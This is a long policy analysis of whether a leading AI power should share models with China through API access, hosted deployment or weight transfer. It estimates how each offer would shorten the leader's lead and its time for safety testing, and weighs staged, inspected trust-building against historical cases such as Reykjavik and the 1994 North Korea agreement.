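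A weight transfer would reassure a rival more than a promise of access. The United States could sign a treaty guaranteeing access, but a later president might withdraw from it. With a weight transfer, the leader permanently gives up its power over that copy. Washington's purchase of GPS satellites that couldn't degrade the civil signal was a similar step.

Once China held the weights, the United States could no longer threaten to take the model back, so it would need another way to hold China to its side of the bargain. China could still lose the rest of the American offer, including access to chips and the next version of the model, but not the copy it already had.

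## How much of the leader's safety margin does each offer use up?

Any offer that strengthens a rival leaves the leader less time for safety work. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and wants to test its next model for three months before release. It has four months to spare. An offer that shortens the lead by three months still leaves enough time for the tests. One that shortens it by five would leave the leader two months ahead, so it would have to cut the testing short or let the rival overtake it.

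An offer can shorten the lead by speeding up the rival's research, by leaking abilities through distillation or theft, or by giving the rival a better model. Each effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that without an offer both sides would advance at the same pace, so the lead, L, would stay constant. If access speeds up the rival's progress by a fraction a, the lead shrinks by aT over T months, so a 10% speedup shortens it by 1.2 months in a year. Distillation adds a one-time loss, d. Having the weights adds an immediate loss, j, equal to the rival's own lag minus the lag of the model it receives.

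Lead after API access, or hosting without theft = L − aT − d

Lead after a weight transfer, or theft = L − aT − j

The second line leaves out d because a rival that has the model doesn't need to imitate it.

The value of *a* depends partly on how well the provider can block requests for help with AI research, which is easiest through an API. For a narrow medical model, *a* would be close to zero however the model was shared.

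### How much do current models speed up AI research?

Most of the measurements come from one developer, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In March, the company asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

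Models are much better at running experiments than at choosing them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked various models what to do next. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

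By August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than one per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the figures measure who does the work, and handing a quarter of it to Claude doesn't necessarily mean finishing a quarter sooner.

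The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, objects that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, accepts that researchers have become more productive but doubts the size of the gain, because a study by the research organisation METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who estimates that researchers became about 1.6 times as productive. Since progress also depends on chips, Todd reckons that this would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic itself estimates that even a fourfold increase in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

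*Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. Todd points out that this is a single data point and that an unusually large training run could explain it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect what happens inside companies.

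All these estimates compare using AI with using none, but China already has good models. Suppose its own models speed up its progress by 15 per cent, and the leader's would speed it up by 20 per cent, as Greenblatt's estimate implies. Switching to the leader's model would then raise China's pace by only about four per cent (1.20 divided by 1.15).

A higher estimate follows from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calculates that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised research productivity by about nine per cent since coding agents appeared. Compounded over the five-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3, that would be a gain of about 54 per cent. If a 60 per cent gain in productivity makes progress 20 per cent faster, as in Todd's calculation, a 54 per cent gain makes it about 18 per cent faster. The nine per cent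 figure rests on engineers' own reports, so 18 per cent is probably too high for the models of spring 2026.

The value for China is probably lower for two other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and related training, and 10 per cent for final training runs. API access would give China ideas and code but no chips to test them on. Some Chinese developers also use American models for research through unofficial channels, so an official offer would add less.

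On the other hand, *a* may be rising. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The current figure is nine per cent, but it has been increasing. Past the threshold, a constant *a* would be a poor guide, because each new model the leader shared would speed up the rival's research by more than the last.

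### The three offers in months

The next table illustrates a one-year agreement in which the leader starts seven months ahead. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show a range, and nobody has measured them for a real offer.

In the low case, the leader offers a model three months behind its best, a is four per cent, distillation uses up half a month of the safety margin, and the recipient fails to steal any hosted weights. In the high case, the leader offers its newest model, a is 20 per cent, and the recipient steals any hosted weights on the first day. Distillation then uses up three months of the margin, roughly the smaller of the gains that Saif Khan's estimate for Chinese developers implies.

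| | Cost in the low case (months) | Lead left | Cost in the high case (months) | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Hosted deployment | 1.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 | None: rival 2.4 ahead |
| Weight transfer | 4.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 | None: rival 2.4 ahead |

In the low case, API access uses up much less than the leader's four spare months. In the high case, distillation uses up three of them at the start, and faster research uses up the fourth within five months. The leader could reduce that loss by blocking use of the API for AI research and watching for distillation.

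Hosted deployment uses up about as much of the leader's safety margin as API access if the hardware protects the weights, and as much as a weight transfer if it doesn't. Averaging the two would mislead a planner, because with even odds of theft in the high case, the average loss would be 7.4 months, but the leader would actually lose either 5.4 or 9.4 months.

Even in the low case, a weight transfer uses up more than the four spare months. After a transfer, the leader is ahead only by the age of the model it gave away, minus whatever the rival gains from faster research. In the low case, that leaves a lead of 2.5 months, whether the leader began seven months ahead or seventeen.

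Counting the full jump is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the recipient can build on the weights as well as if it had trained them itself. If only half of the jump carried over into the recipient's next models, the low-case transfer would use up 2.5 months of the leader's margin, and the leader would still have time to do its testing.

The leader might also rebuild its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that developers with the most computing power tend to reach new abilities first even as older ones spread, because the same improvements in chips and algorithms help those developers too. American companies have a large advantage in computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If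 the leader advanced 20 per cent faster than the rival, it could regain four months of its lead over twenty months, but that would be too slow for a leader that needs to run its tests this winter.

### When a smaller lead can be safer

These reductions in the safety margin don't account for any effect on the rival's willingness to take risks. If access makes the rival less desperate to win, the leader may be able to take more care even though its lead is smaller.

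*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from zero (no precautions) to one (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values a disaster at zero, its own success at one, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from zero, where a team doesn't care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

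Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to slightly less than s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore accept second place if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that the second team will tolerate, which is the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or one if the gap is larger. An offer that shrinks the gap therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger percentage. For example, with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5. If an offer cuts the gap to 0.3 and enmity to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. If enmity falls only to 0.7, safety drops to about 0.43.

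If the gap is proportional to the lead in months, API access in the low case shrinks it by 14 per cent, so enmity would have to fall by more than 14 per cent. For a weight transfer in the low case, enmity would have to fall by more than 64 per cent. Handing over the newest weights closes the gap, and the model then predicts no precautions unless enmity disappears too.

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. Transferring weights would reassure a rival more than providing access would, so the offer that uses up the most safety margin may also reduce enmity the most, though nobody has measured by how much.

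Inspection could reduce safety, because telling each government exactly how close the other is might tempt the one behind to gamble. The safest version of the model is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In that version, the gap has no effect on safety, and any fall in enmity helps. But the model has no enforceable agreements, and the main purpose of inspection is to make them possible.

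The model's other assumptions also limit how well it applies to the United States and China. The first team to finish wins everything, all teams have the same enmity, and chance fixes their capabilities at the start, so no team can catch up, pause or learn from a shared AI model. The two countries' real competition may have no end point. If a state can lose this year and recover the next, it has less reason to abandon precautions than a team in the model does.

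### Anthropic's case for a wide lead

In May 2026, a month after announcing Mythos, Anthropic published *2028*, which argues for making the lead much longer. It claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips, closing off remote access to them and stopping distillation. In one of the two futures it describes, these policies succeed and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, partly because they kept using American models for AI research. Companies then feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them.

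Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they work best when the American lead is large, so it would probably see even API access for China as a serious concession.

In the race model, a wider gap lets the leader take more care, provided that the rival's enmity doesn't rise as fast. But this improves safety only if the leader spends the extra time on it. Mint reports that about six per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety work needs few chips. Still, an American company with a two-year lead might use most of that time to build more powerful models. Ghaffary notes that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, and that Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

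Anthropic rejects the objection that restrictions make China develop faster, pointing out that Beijing launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the export controls. It also cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only four per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. Epoch AI takes the objection more seriously for algorithms, because a shortage of chips pushes developers to try risky ideas that save computing power. But it doubts that such ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. On this evidence, restrictions on chips probably lengthen the lead for the next few years.

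There is less evidence about restrictions on models. In the low case, offering API access would use up none of the leader's safety margin only if refusing it would speed up China's own development by about eight per cent or more. China's experience with satellite navigation makes some speed-up plausible, although building BeiDou took decades.

A second objection is that the present lead is too small to justify refusing to share. If it is about four months, as Epoch AI's measurements suggest, a leader that wants three months for testing has only one to spare. A deal that slowed the rival might add several months to the lead, more than the one month that refusing would save.

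MacCarthy instead wants American and Chinese models tested to the same standards before release, covering cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He was arguing against the two countries banning each other's models and doesn't discuss safety margins, but his proposal would affect them. If both sides had to spend three months testing, the leader wouldn't lose any of its lead by doing so.

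A wide lead would also make sharing less risky. A leader 18 months ahead could hand over a nine-month-old model and still be nine months ahead. Anthropic doesn't propose this, but its policies would make such a transfer much safer than it is today.

### How much of the rival's work would have to stop?

An offer pays for itself if the recipient slows down enough to restore the original lead. Suppose it stops a share q of its frontier work and its progress falls in proportion. Access speeds up only the work that continues, so the recipient advances at (1 − q)(1 + a) of its original pace. If D is the one-off loss, either d or j, the leader breaks even when

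q = 1 − (1 − D/T) / (1 + a)

The table uses the same assumptions as before. Its last column gives the smaller slowdown that would leave the leader three months for testing at the end of the first year.

| | Break even in one year (%) | Break even in two years (%) | Keep three months after one year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access, low case | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| API access, high case | 38 | 27 | 10 |
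| Weight transfer, low case | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| Weight transfer, high case | 65 | 41 | 38 |

Hosted deployment uses up as much of the leader's safety margin as API access in the low case, and as much as a weight transfer in the high case. Longer agreements need a smaller slowdown because they spread the one-off loss over more months, but this holds only if the agreements last.

The figures for weight transfers do not show when the leader loses its margin. If the leader hands over its newest weights, its lead falls to zero on the first day. Even if the recipient stops 65 per cent of its work, the leader needs about five months to regain a three-month lead. It would therefore have no margin for testing when the agreement was new and trust was probably lowest.

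The assumption that progress falls in proportion to effort also tends to overstate the slowdown. The recipient would stop its least promising projects first if it could choose, so a 36 per cent cut in work might slow its progress by much less than 36 per cent. A ban on large training runs would avoid that problem, but researchers could keep developing better methods on a small scale and use them all at once when the ban ended.

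Inspectors would struggle to confirm an eight per cent slowdown, since a bad quarter or a late chip delivery could look the same. The recipient could instead stop all frontier training for a fixed period. Under a one-year agreement, the pause needed to break even on API access would be about one month in the low case and four and a half months in the high case. For a weight transfer, it would be a little over four months in the low case and nearly eight in the high case.

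In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

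## Can trust be built in steps from API access to hosted deployment to weights?

If each side fears that the other will cheat in secret, they could begin with a small exchange and expand it as long as both keep their word. The leader might start with API access, which it can end the same day, then allow hosted deployment, and hand over weights only after years of good conduct. This can work only if good conduct at one stage is evidence of how a side will behave at the next, and if both sides still have something to lose at the end.

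### Why states struggle to keep promises

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines why states sometimes fight when a peaceful deal would leave both better off. One reason is that no higher authority can make them keep the deal. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise to be generous later, but it will want to renegotiate once it is the stronger side. The other state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

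Let d be the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy, and Δ the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to it. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3, the rising state will then be able to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting and won't accept less. That would leave the declining state only 0.44, so it fights now. If its chance were falling only to 0.4, waiting would leave it 0.52, so it would keep the peace.

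In an AI agreement, each side would grow stronger at a different time, and each can foresee before signing that the other will then be tempted to break it. While the recipient holds back its own training, the leader pulls further ahead, needs that restraint less, and so has less reason to keep sharing. Once the recipient has the weights, it is stronger and has less reason to keep its side of the agreement.

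Either side could also break the agreement without a war, by walking out and racing. That would destroy much less value than a war, so a smaller shift in power could be enough to cause it. If a war destroys a fifth of the value, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If walking out destroyed only a twentieth, a shift of about five points would be enough. This stretches the model, which assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, but it suggests that an AI agreement could break down more easily than a peace.

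### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Ronald Reagan made the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, an offer of this kind at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Moscow worried that the United States might strike first and use the shield to stop the retaliation. Reagan said he would agree at once to a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of SDI as the two sides eliminated their ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

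Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that sharing its high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Gorbachev doubted Reagan knew what the project contained.

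The next day they discussed a two-stage plan in which each side would halve its strategic weapons by the end of 1991 and eliminate at least its ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. Reagan again promised to make the defences available. According to the U.S. State Department's *Cold War* (1986), Gorbachev warned that if an agreement had a winner and a loser, the loser would take steps to undermine it. He also wanted testing of the space-based parts confined to the laboratory for ten years, and the talks ended over that demand, the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot* reported. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the American proposals required exceptional trust, according to the National Security Archive.

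Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the promise even if Reagan meant it. Reagan was due to leave office in January 1989, almost eight years before the second stage would end, so his successors would have had to keep his word. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI programme, which had never deployed a shield that could be shared.

Gorbachev's point about milk factories also applies to AI. He judged a promise to share the most advanced American technology by the United States' unwillingness to sell ordinary machinery. Selling the machinery first would have been a small concession for Washington and given him some evidence that the promise was sincere. If Washington had offered frontier weights at the Shenzhen meeting, days after tightening its chip controls, Xi could have answered much as Gorbachev did.

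### Three theories of starting small

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile states to start reducing tension before they trust each other. One state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other does, the first makes a larger concession. Throughout, the first state keeps enough weapons to defend itself, so a disappointing response does it little harm. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT.

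President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But negotiators had been discussing a ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous October, so Kennedy's announcement may have done less to bring about the treaty than it appears.

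The political scientist Andrew Kydd added that a concession should persuade the other side only if a state that planned to cheat would be reluctant to make it. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so the cut was good evidence that Gorbachev did not intend to. The concession must also be safe enough for an honest state to make, since few governments would disarm completely to prove their good intentions.

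The economist Joel Watson studied how fast the stakes should rise. In his model in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), two partners are unsure of each other's character. They choose together how much is at stake, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. They start with little at stake and increase it over time. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that two good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first, which is encouraging for Washington and Beijing.

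*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a situation closer to one state making an offer to another. One party sets the size of the project in each period, and the other decides whether to cooperate. Only the second party knows how much it would gain by betraying the first. A leading AI power would likewise have to decide how much access to give without knowing what China could do with stolen weights.

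*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) tested a simple version of building trust in steps in the laboratory. Pairs of people played two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. The paper concludes that starting small can increase cooperation if the second round has larger stakes, but not too much larger. In other laboratory games, groups reached a demanding target more often when it rose gradually than when it started low and then jumped. An API suits this approach because the provider can raise the recipient's allowance in small steps, for example by a tenth each month. The step from a hosted model to a usable copy of the weights is much harder to divide.

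### When keeping faith pays

At any stage, a self-interested recipient keeps the agreement only if

G ≤ δV

where G is what it would gain by cheating now and V is the value, counted from the next stage, of everything it expects from staying in the agreement. The discount factor, δ, is a number below one that makes later benefits count for less than immediate ones. The same condition applies to the leader, whose G is what it would gain by cutting off a recipient that has fallen behind.

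Suppose the agreement is worth ten units a year to the recipient, δ is 0.9 per year, and cheating would bring a one-time gain of 40. If the agreement has no end date, its future benefits are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, or 90 in total, so the recipient gains more by complying. If only two years remain, the benefits are worth 17.1, and cheating is the better choice. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* similarly argues that if the first stakes are large compared with later ones, the agent takes the immediate gain and ignores its reputation.

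A leader can weaken the recipient's incentive to comply by being unreliable, because a recipient that expects to lose its access anyway might as well cheat first. If there is a 30 per cent chance each year that the agreement will collapse whatever the recipient does, the value of the endless agreement falls from 90 to 17. Events like the suspension of June 2026, which affected foreign customers who had broken no rule, would lead a recipient to expect such a collapse.

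Deterrence also depends on how much cheating inspectors would catch. If they would catch only half, the recipient's average loss from cheating falls from 90 to 45, which is still just enough to deter it from taking 40.

### What good conduct can prove

The leader might also hope to learn whether the recipient is trustworthy, meaning that it would keep the agreement even when cheating paid. Suppose the leader begins with a probability of 0.3 that it is. A trustworthy recipient always behaves well, and an untrustworthy one cheats half the time. If q is the leader's present belief and c is the chance that an untrustworthy recipient passes a stage without visible cheating, a clean stage raises the belief to

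q / (q + (1 − q)c)

With these numbers, that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. After a second clean stage, it rises to about 0.63. An observed violation would reduce it to zero, because in this simple model a trustworthy recipient never cheats.

The result depends heavily on how an untrustworthy recipient behaves. The table gives the leader's belief after a number of clean stages under four assumptions about that behavior.

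| Clean stages | Cheats half the time, always caught | Cheats half the time, caught half the time | Half of untrustworthy recipients wait for the weights | All of them wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The leader learns nothing from good conduct if every cheat is patient enough to wait for the weights, because cheats and honest partners then behave identically until the final stage. Even if only half of the possible cheats would wait, the probability the leader assigns to the partner being honest never rises above about 0.46. If a betrayal after the transfer would harm the leader three times as much as a successful transfer would benefit it, the leader should require a probability above 0.75 before handing over the weights. Four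 clean stages would be enough under the earlier assumption, but no number would be enough if half or all of the possible cheats would wait.

A state that plans to misuse the weights has good reason to comply with the API terms until it receives them. Suppose cheating on those terms would gain it five units today, while waiting two years would let it misuse the weights for a gain of 50. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the later gain is worth 40.5 today. Cheating now would be the better choice only if the later gain were about six or less, and the benefits of two more years of access would lower that threshold further. This is one reason that compliance at the API stage is a poor test of whether a state can be trusted with weights when the stakes rise sharply between the two.

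### A possible ladder

No government has proposed a full sequence of stages, so the one below is only an illustration. It assumes the recipient starts four months behind the leader.

| Stage and minimum length | Leader gives | Recipient gives | What inspectors check | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow API access, 6 months | A tool that repairs software | Closes proxy services and declares its large data centres | Providers' counts of proxy traffic; satellite images | A large undeclared data centre, or no fall in proxy traffic |
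| 2. General API access, 12 months | A current model, a minimum speed and 90 days' notice of a cut-off | Keeps training runs below an agreed size | Data centres, at short notice; chip records | A refused visit or an oversized run |
| 3. Hosted deployment, 12 months | A six-month-old model on sealed machines, as well as the API | Halts frontier training but keeps its chips and staff | Seals, the number of machines, and what the recipient's other chips are doing | A broken seal, a missing machine or secret training |
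| 4. Weights, no fixed end | A six-month-old model, then regular updates | Continues the halt and does not pass the weights on | The halt, as in stage 3 | Nothing can; the leader can only withhold updates and other benefits |

A violation in the first stage would end the access. The recipient should also be able to step back. If the leader slowed the service or missed a key renewal during the third stage, the recipient could restart some training. It would need to keep its engineers and chips to make that threat believable. Halting training while keeping both would reassure the leader less than dismantling the programme, but a prudent recipient would be much more likely to accept a halt.

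Each stage could contain smaller exchanges. In the second stage, for example, the leader might raise the daily allowance after every successful inspection, so that neither side would have to do much before the other responded. In the third stage, an outside party could hold part of the authority to renew the keys, to stop the leader from ending the service for unrelated reasons.

False alarms could derail a staged agreement if it returns the recipient to an earlier stage too readily. If inspectors visit every quarter and have a five per cent chance each time of reporting a violation that did not happen, the chance of at least one false alarm in the ten quarters before the transfer is about 40 per cent. It would be wiser to keep the recipient at its current stage after a bad report, inspect again within weeks, and send it back only if the second report agreed.

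The third stage deliberately uses an old model. On the first day, a recipient four months behind the leader would gain nothing by stealing a six-month-old model. But as the halt continued, the recipient's own models would age while the leader kept replacing the hosted model with newer versions, so theft would become more attractive every month. If the hardware couldn't protect the weights, the recipient could reach the fourth stage without the leader's consent.

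### Why the last step is different

Powell discusses a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to military strength. If each small gain in land brings only a small gain in strength, the two never fight. The rising state keeps asking for slightly more, and the other always finds it just worthwhile to concede. But if a gain in land makes strength jump, as when a state acquires a mountain pass, bargaining can end in war even though a peaceful division would leave both better off.

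API access resembles the gradual part of that territory, and weights the pass. Taking the steps in order also makes the jump to weights bigger, because a recipient that began four months behind would be 16 months behind after the twelve-month halt in the third stage. Receiving six-month-old weights would then move it forward by ten months in a day.

The leader could try to split the jump by giving older weights first, but the recipient would fall further behind again while the leader waited to see how it used them. If the recipient got ten-month-old weights, it would be 13 months behind after three months, and the leader would have to give it another six months' progress to cut its lag to seven. This would replace one jump of ten months with two of six, which is only a little gentler.

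Smaller steps might not be enough to prevent war. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that extends this kind of theory, finds that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist. Fearon's peaceful result is hardly comforting for a leader either, because the conceding state avoids war by giving up a little more each time.

Transferring the weights also weakens the supplier's ability to punish cheating. In the first three stages, a recipient that cheats should lose access to the model. In the fourth, it keeps its copy, so the only penalty is losing V, the value of what it still expects to receive. If the weights are the last thing on offer, V is close to zero and the condition for compliance fails immediately.

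### Can updates keep the recipient honest?

Regular updates would give the recipient a reason to keep the agreement after the transfer, but only if they came often. Suppose the recipient could restart training from the transferred weights and, after its long halt, progress at half the leader's pace. If it received a six-month-old model and then broke the agreement, it would be nine months behind after half a year and twelve after a year. If it kept the agreement and received a six-month-old model once a year, it would be 18 months behind just before each delivery, so cheating would give it the better model throughout the year.

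With deliveries every three months, an honest recipient would never be more than nine months behind. A recipient that cheated would be further behind than that after half a year, and the gap would keep growing, so the promise of updates would be valuable. The promise would be less valuable if the recipient's own laboratories progressed faster. If they matched the leader's pace, a recipient that cheated would stay six months behind, and the updates would save it money without giving it a better model.

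These updates also make the recipient depend on the leader again, although much less than API access would. If the leader stopped sending them, the recipient would still have a model at most nine months behind and could resume training from it. The leader would have to keep giving away weights every quarter for as long as it wanted the halt to last. It would still have a six-month lead, provided the recipient was not secretly training a better model.

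To give both sides more to lose, each could deposit a large sum with a neutral country, which would pay it to the other if the depositor broke the agreement. This would make cheating more expensive without strengthening anyone's AI. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power, and the two sides would still need to agree on who judged violations.

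### Will AI wait for the schedule?

The first three stages take 30 months. If the best models kept improving at their recent pace, they would gain 35 to 37 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, about seven times the present gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Negotiators could spend two years building trust over tools for repairing software, and then have to negotiate over models that do most AI research themselves. A recipient that expected the leader to gain a decisive military advantage before the fourth stage might leave the agreement early.

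The two sides could partly solve this by tying the stages to what the models can do. If any new model passed an agreed test for cyber attack or autonomous research, both would pause at the current stage and review the limits before going on. They could also shorten the stages and inspect more often. But monthly visits give more evidence than quarterly ones only if the recipient has a new chance to cheat each month, and they can't expose a recipient that is waiting until later to cheat. Moving quickly through the stages would therefore mean the leader hands over weights on little evidence, though moving slowly risks missing the period that matters.

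### Could the stages test the wrong things?

North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States shows how a staged deal can fail. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and in return the United States promised heavy fuel oil and, in stages, two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. International inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The reactors were also years behind schedule, which gave North Korea reason to doubt American promises.

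Inspectors of an AI agreement could make a similar mistake. They might correctly report for two years that China was keeping its training runs below the limit, while Chinese researchers developed methods that needed fewer chips. Good conduct with a monitored API is also weak evidence of how a state would use unmonitored weights, because the monitoring may have caused the good conduct.

Kydd's idea offers the best reply. The leader should ask for things that a patient cheat would need later. Such a state gives up almost nothing by obeying the terms of an API. Moving most of its advanced chips into declared data centres, where inspectors can see how they are used, would make a secret training programme much harder to run. A cheat would be reluctant to agree, so the leader would learn more from agreement than from several clean inspections. Moving the chips would also reduce G, the gain from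 cheating, whether or not the recipient was trustworthy.

An honest recipient might refuse as well, because those chips would protect it if the United States broke its promise. The leader could make refusal less likely by opening some of its own facilities to inspection at the same time, such as the data centres where it trains its newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably object to Chinese inspectors in those buildings, and both governments might accept nothing more than inspection by a neutral country's engineers.
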